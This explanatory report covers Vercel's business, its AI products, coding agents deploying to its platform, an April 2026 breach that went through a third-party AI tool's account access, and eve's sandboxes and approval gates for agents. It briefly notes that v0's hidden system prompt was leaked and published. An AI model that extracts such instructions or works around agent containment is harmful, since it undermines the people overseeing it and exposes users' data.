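The figures for late 2026 imply much faster growth. An increase of 86% in a year is about 5% a month, but going from $340 million in February to $700 million in November takes more than 8% a month. The Information's figure of $600 million for October also suggests faster growth, as does the rapid rise in the number of sites that coding agents put on Vercel. It is fairly certain that growth sped up, but the exact level of revenue is less certain until the company gives a new figure.

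Revenue growth explains most of the jump in Vercel's valuation between May 2024 and September 2025, when revenue more than doubled. Investors also valued the company at a higher multiple. If revenue grew steadily between the figures the company reported, the valuation rose from about 28 times annualized revenue to about 37 times.

These figures don't show whether Vercel makes a profit. In 2025, when it had about 650 employees, the company declined to tell The Information whether it was profitable. Its chief financial officer, Marten Abrahamsen, said only that it put all the money from customers and investors back into the business.

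### The 2025 boycott

In late September 2025, within days of the funding round that valued Vercel at $9.3 billion, Rauch posted a selfie with Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, on X. They had met in New York, where Netanyahu was holding a private meeting with technology executives about AI and its uses in Israel's economy and defence. Rauch wrote that he had enjoyed their discussion of AI education and was optimistic about peace for Israel and its neighbours.

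Many developers were angry that he had posted a friendly picture with Netanyahu during the Gaza war. The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu in November 2024 over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza, and critics accused Israel of genocide. Some users deleted their Vercel accounts and moved their sites. Tech for Palestine, a campaign group, endorsed a boycott and encouraged people to switch to Netlify, a rival host. Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, which also hosts software, offered help and discounts to businesses that wanted to leave.

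The boycott did not visibly slow Vercel's growth, which was 82% a year when the company announced the round and 86% five months later. But revenue is a poor measure of how many people left, because individual developers often use the free plan and thousands of them could leave without affecting sales. Sales may suffer later if those developers choose different tools for their employers, since Vercel has always relied on developers who try its products at home and then bring them to work.

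### Plans to go public

In December 2020, Tyson Clark, a partner at GV, one of Vercel's investors, told VentureBeat that he would ideally like to see Vercel become a public company, although he doubted that its part of the market had room for more than two.

In August 2024, Rauch told Forbes Argentina that going public was the next step, that Vercel was already large enough, and that it was putting the necessary controls in place, according to a translation by Access IPOs. In Fortune's *Former Stripe CBO Jeanne DeWitt Grosser joins Vercel as COO* (2025), he again spoke of preparing for a listing and said there was no "definitive timeline". The same year, Vercel hired Werner Schwock as chief accounting officer, a job he had held at the software company HashiCorp.

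Rauch sounded more confident at the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026, where he said that he could not name a quarter for an IPO but that the company was ready and "getting more ready for it every day". He attributed the company's growth to a surge in applications made with AI, Hawley reported in *Vercel Eyes IPO as AI Agents Fuel 240% Revenue Surge*. That August, Vercel appointed Amit Agarwal to its board (Vercel, 2026). Agarwal is a former president of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring servers, and he helped it grow from a start-up to a listed company.

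Vercel had still not publicly filed to list its shares by late November 2026. American rules let companies submit their first drafts confidentially, so it may be further along than it appears. It is under less pressure to list than many start-ups of its age because the 2025 share sale let employees and early investors sell some of their shares.

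## The turn to AI products, 2023 to 2026

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program that runs on a large language model, in late 2022, Rauch and his colleagues noticed that it was very good at writing React code. When Rauch presented Next.js, he used to count the steps and characters a developer needed to make a first page. A language model could remove nearly all of them. In Sequoia Capital's mid-2025 interview *Vercel CEO Guillermo Rauch*, he called this a generational step beyond frameworks.

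Vercel released two AI products in 2023. The AI SDK is a library that helps programmers use language models in their applications. The other product, v0, writes code from a description in plain English.

### The AI SDK

In early 2023, a shop could pay a company such as OpenAI to have its model answer customers' questions about products, but the shop's programmers had to build the rest of the chat box themselves. Code for one company's model was hard to move to another's because the companies used different formats for requests and answers. A long answer might take 20 seconds to write. To show the words as they came, the shop's server had to keep a connection open and pass on each fragment, and code in the browser had to add it to the text on the screen. The application also had to keep track of the conversation, so that a customer could ask "does it come in blue?" without naming the product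 again. A programming book from Manning gives these problems as reasons to use a library.

The AI SDK is free and open source, and the oldest files in its public code date from June 2023. Vercel's launch example is about 40 lines long. A function on the server receives the conversation so far, sends it to an OpenAI model and streams the reply to the browser. There, a function called useChat stores the messages and updates the page as new words arrive.

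That first version supported several model providers, but the example still contained code specific to OpenAI. By 2024 Vercel was advertising that developers could change providers by editing one line. The shop could then try a cheaper model in minutes, though it would still have to check that the new model's answers were good enough.

Vercel had spent years on technology for sending web pages in pieces. Rauch told Sequoia Capital that the company could reuse much of it for language models, whose answers can be sent the same way.

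Vercel also runs AI Gateway, which passes an application's requests to any of several hundred models and can try another provider if one fails. Vercel says the gateway's traffic grew from about 2 trillion to 20 trillion tokens a month in the six months to June 2026. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Sacra reports that Vercel adds no markup to the price of tokens, so this growth probably earns the company little directly.

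### v0, from interface parts to whole applications

Vercel introduced v0 in September 2023, and 100,000 people joined the waiting list in three weeks, according to Vercel's *What will you ship?*. A user described part of a website, such as a pricing page, and v0 wrote React code for it. The user chose a version, asked for changes, and copied the code into their own project. Someone still had to make the buttons work, store any data and put the site online.

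The free plan came with 200 credits a month. A new design used 30 credits and each further version used 10, so a free user could make one pricing page and revise it 17 times. Paid plans cost $10 to $50 a month.

Over the next two years v0 took over more of the programmer's work. Willison (2024), in *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0*, described it as a bot that would build "a full application". Someone had published v0's hidden instructions to its language model. Vercel had at first gone to great lengths to protect these instructions, but Malte Ubl, its chief technology officer, replied that the company no longer worried about leaks because the instructions were of little use without Vercel's tests, models and interface. In August 2025 Vercel moved the product from v0.dev to v0.app. Its slogan, according to Product Hunt's *v0 by Vercel*, changed from "copy, paste, ship" in 2023 to "The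 AI builder for everyone".

A tutorial from Vercel follows a request for a blog through the newer version:

1. The user describes the blog. v0 writes the server code and the React components, and shows a working home page, a list of posts and a page for each post.
2. The user clicks around. One tab shows the requests reaching the server, and another shows every file, which the user can read and edit.
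3. The user asks for a search bar to filter posts by title. v0 makes a new version and keeps the old one, so the user can go back.
4. The user presses "Publish" and names the project, and v0 puts the blog online through Vercel.

This worked well for new projects but less well for companies that already had a website. A marketing employee might make a good page in v0, and an engineer would then spend weeks rewriting it to fit the company's code. Tom Occhino, Vercel's chief product officer, also warned of "the world's largest shadow IT problem" in VentureBeat's *Vercel rebuilt v0 to tackle the 90% problem*. Shadow IT is software that employees use without their company's approval. Employees were pasting passwords into prompts and putting applications online that nobody was checking.

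Vercel rebuilt v0 in February 2026 to deal with both problems. Vercel's *Introducing the new v0* promised "no more copying code back and forth". The tool could now load a company's existing code from GitHub and its settings from Vercel, then propose changes on GitHub for engineers to review.

Rauch said in mid-2025 that over 3 million people had used v0. Vercel (2025) put the number at more than 3.5 million by September and reported that business accounts brought in over half of v0's revenue. In February 2026, Zeb Hermann, who runs v0, gave a figure of over 4 million. The tool was therefore gaining somewhat more than 100,000 new users a month, at a fairly steady rate. All three figures are running totals, so they don't show how many people still use v0.

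### Rauch's case for AI-written software

Rauch mainly argued that far more people would be able to make software. He estimated that the world had millions or tens of millions of developers, and told Sequoia Capital that v0 was attracting designers, marketers and "basically anybody with a keyboard". Vercel's user base, which had taken years to build, then doubled in a year. He heard that start-up founders were showing investors working v0 prototypes instead of slides.

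He expected people to stop installing programs as well. He reasoned that if an AI system can write a suitable program faster than someone can find, download and set one up, no one needs to keep the program afterwards. "I'm Team Fully Generative Software forever," he said. Hawley reported that he made a similar argument about companies at the HumanX conference in April 2026, saying that AI agents would make it easier to generate a custom program than to buy one.

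This is most convincing for small tools, such as a page that compares three mortgage offers. It is less convincing for a company's payroll program, which has to give the same results next month and let someone check how it reached them. Vercel has developed v0 toward this second kind of software, adding reviews and a connection to existing code in the 2026 version. Those features matter only for software that people intend to keep.

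Rauch's third prediction was that AI agents would become customers. He thought companies should design their tools with language models in mind, because programmers like short commands but a model may do better with longer, more explicit ones. Vercel already had some evidence that models affected sales. At a 2025 conference, visitors told its staff that they had heard of the company because ChatGPT recommended it. Rauch could not say exactly why, but pointed to the amount of writing about Vercel in the text such models learn from.

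By 2026 he was applying these ideas to his own company. He said at a private session with start-up founders that a software company would become "an AI factory", according to *Meet your new customer*, an account by the investor Notable Capital. When he had a question, he had begun asking his executives which agent could find the answer. On the Delphi podcast that October, he imagined one person running a trillion-dollar company with specialized agents, according to a Chinese translation on the business site Huxiu. People would mainly decide where to put money and resources. He also predicted that business software would lose its value if agents could not connect to it.

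### Reliability and security

Rauch has been optimistic about the security of AI-written code. He told Sequoia Capital that "the next Heartbleed won't happen in a world of AI-written code", referring to a 2014 flaw in a common encryption library that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. He expected models to get better at programming languages that rule out whole classes of mistake. OpenAI's o3 model had also recently helped someone find a serious flaw in Linux, and he argued that there were too few human experts to look for all such flaws.

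In the same interview he acknowledged that language models were putting database passwords into code that runs in the browser, where any visitor can read them. v0 can move such code to the server before it publishes a site. Rauch said that in 2025 v0 was preventing about 1,000 vulnerabilities a day that the underlying model would otherwise have introduced. The figure does not include the ones that v0 missed.

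Rauch said that non-programmers give up quickly when something breaks because they have not spent years dealing with error messages. Vercel trained its own model to work alongside a leading company's model in v0 and make the generated code more reliable.

His later comments were more critical of the code itself. In *Will Agents Surpass Humans?*, a June 2026 interview, he complained that coding agents are good at "adding, adding, adding, adding", while the best changes to a program often delete code. He thought newer models were better at design and more willing to object to a bad request. On the Delphi podcast he warned that an agent could write two million tests that look rigorous and still deliver rubbish. A test is a small program that checks one part of a larger one, and an agent that misunderstands the task can write tests that contain the same mistake. He recommended testing the finished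 product as a real user would. For the shop, that means searching for a product, paying for it and seeing whether the order arrives.

### From writing code to hosting it

Most of the AI-written software that reached Vercel came from tools other than v0, as programmers turned to coding agents, which write, test and often deploy software with little human direction. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, can edit a project's files and run commands, for example. An agent can put a program online with a single Vercel command, open the address it receives to check its work, fix any problems and publish the result without clicking through a settings page. In March 2026 Rauch told Forbes that Vercel wanted to become "the infrastructure layer of this new generation of software".

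That spring, Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* reported that coding agents were starting over 30% of deployments and that the weekly total had doubled in three months. Claude Code accounted for 75% of the agents' deployments, Lovable and v0 together for 6%, and the code editor Cursor for 1.5%. Claude Code therefore started more than a fifth of all deployments on Vercel, and Lovable and v0 together started about 2%.

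Vercel attributed the doubling to agents, but people must have been deploying more too. If weekly deployments rose from 100 to 200 and agents started about 60 of the 200, then people started about 140, up from at most 100, an increase of at least 40%. Some of these people were probably publishing code that agents had written.

At an event in June 2026, Vercel said that agents triggered more than half of deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. *Introducing eve*, Vercel's post about a product it launched there, put the share at around 29%. That number was probably out of date, because it is so close to the spring figure. Vercel has since reported more than 50% for September.

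Rauch said in April that 30% of the apps running on Vercel came from agents. In October, The Information's *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do* used a different measure, attributing about half of the company's new business to agents.

| Date | Agents' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | under 3% | deployments |
| Spring 2026 | over 30% | deployments |
| April 2026 | 30% | apps running on Vercel |
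| June 2026 | over 50% | deployments |
| October 2026 | about half | new business |

A company might have ten apps on Vercel, three of them built by an agent. If people update each of their seven apps once a week, and the agent updates each of its three apps four times a week, the agent has made 30% of the apps but 12 of the 19 deployments, or 63%. Rauch said in June that teams using Claude Code deployed five times as often, so the gap can be large in practice. Although the share of deployments is a good measure of agents' activity, it is therefore a poor guide to how much of Vercel's income depends on them.

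While Vercel's hosting business grew, v0 lost ground to Lovable and Replit, according to *$340M/year Heroku for Claude Code*, Asplund's analysis for Sacra. Asplund estimates annualized revenue of $500 million in May 2026 for Lovable, which is aimed at people who don't program, and $525 million in April for Replit. Each was earning more than all of Vercel, including v0, had in February. Both rivals had grown many times over in 2025, while v0 was adding users at a steady rate. v0 very probably did lose ground, but Asplund gives no revenue figure for it, so the size of the loss is unclear. The 6% share of deployments is weaker evidence, because Lovable and Replit host many of their customers' applications themselves, and Vercel's count leaves those out.

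Vercel has missed out on some of the better margins that Sacra expected from v0 because it lost that contest, but it still benefits when people build with other tools. Its reliance on Claude Code may be the larger risk. If Anthropic started recommending another host, or offered hosting itself, Vercel could lose a large part of its new traffic.

### The April 2026 breach

In April 2026, Vercel disclosed that an attacker had read some of the "environment variables" stored by its customers. Programs usually read their passwords and other settings from these variables, which customers enter on Vercel and keep separate from their code.

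The attack began at Context.ai, a small company. A Vercel employee used its AI tool, which had permission to connect to the employee's Google work account. The attacker broke into Context.ai and used that connection to take over the Google account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and began listing and decrypting customers' settings, according to Vercel (2026).

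Customers could mark a setting as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back. The attacker obtained settings without this mark. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", which is misleading because they might include a database password that a customer had not marked. Vercel told customers to treat all such values as potentially exposed and replace them. Deleting a project was not enough, since a stolen password would still open the database.

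The security company Trend Micro dates the takeover of the Google account to March. Vercel published its first notice on 19 April, and Rauch named Context.ai on X the same day. One customer said OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, but nobody else has confirmed this. There was also a claim that criminals were offering Vercel's data for sale, which Trend Micro treats as unverified.

Vercel first contacted what it called a limited subset of customers, and later found a small number of further accounts that the attacker had compromised. It has not published a total. It informed the police and brought in Mandiant, Google's security firm. It also checked the open-source packages it publishes with GitHub, Microsoft and others, and found no tampering. Because so many sites install Next.js, a hidden change to it could have spread far beyond Vercel's own customers. The company promised safer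 default settings and a page where a team can review all its environment variables. It closed the incident on 16 October.

### eve and the other agent tools

Vercel's main new product of 2026 was eve, an open-source framework for building agents. Rauch introduced it in London in June and called it "Next.js for agents". Vercel's staff had built hundreds of agents and internal applications, and each team had written its own code for the same basic tasks, such as saving progress and connecting to the workplace chat service Slack.

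Much as a file in the "pages" folder of Next.js becomes a page, a file in an eve agent's folder becomes something the agent can do. Vercel's example is an agent that answers questions about a company's sales:

- One file names the language model, and another contains standing instructions in plain English.
- A "tools" folder holds the actions the agent can take, such as searching the sales database.
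- A "skills" folder holds knowledge that the agent loads when it needs it, such as the company's definition of revenue.
- Other folders hold its connections to services such as Slack, its timetable, and any helper agents.

When someone asks what revenue was last week, the agent loads the definition, searches the database and answers with a figure that excludes refunds. The framework saves each step, so the agent can continue after a crash or wait days for a reply. Developers can require a person's approval for some actions, such as searches that would read more than 50 gigabytes. They can also write tests for the agent. One test in Vercel's example sends the agent the revenue question, then checks that it searched the database and used the words "net of refunds" in its answer.

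Agents can also write and run new programs, which eve keeps in a sandbox, an isolated computer with limited access to anything else. Rauch compared this to giving a new employee a computer and then restricting what it can reach. Vercel charges for a sandbox only while it is computing. A model may run for 15 minutes before writing any code, but it runs on the model company's machines, so the sandbox can sit idle and cost little.

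At launch, eve could deploy agents only to Vercel, though the company promised support for other hosts. This left eve open to the complaint that critics had long made about Next.js.

In the announcement of eve, Vercel says it runs more than a hundred agents of its own and gives figures for several. Its data agent, d0, answers over 30,000 questions a month, about two per employee per working day, and can show people only the data they already have permission to see. A support agent resolves 92% of tickets without help, though Vercel doesn't say how many of those customers were satisfied. A sales agent costs about $5,000 a year and returns 32 times that, or about $160,000, which is very small for a company of Vercel's size.

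Several other tools limit what agents can do or who can reach their work. Vercel Connect gives an agent temporary access to another service instead of a permanent password, so a stolen credential does less damage. Passport keeps a company's internal applications behind its normal login. Vercel Agent investigates faults in running websites and proposes repairs, but by default it can't change anything. In July Vercel also bought Better Auth, which makes login software, and Stakpak, whose agents maintain running programs.

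At an event in October, Vercel released Drives, which gives sandboxes permanent storage (EconoTimes, *Vercel Makes Drives Generally Available, Puts Two Agent Tools in Beta*, 2026). In November it released version 1.0 of eve, along with Vercel Board, an experimental message board where teams of agents divide up tasks and share information about a project.
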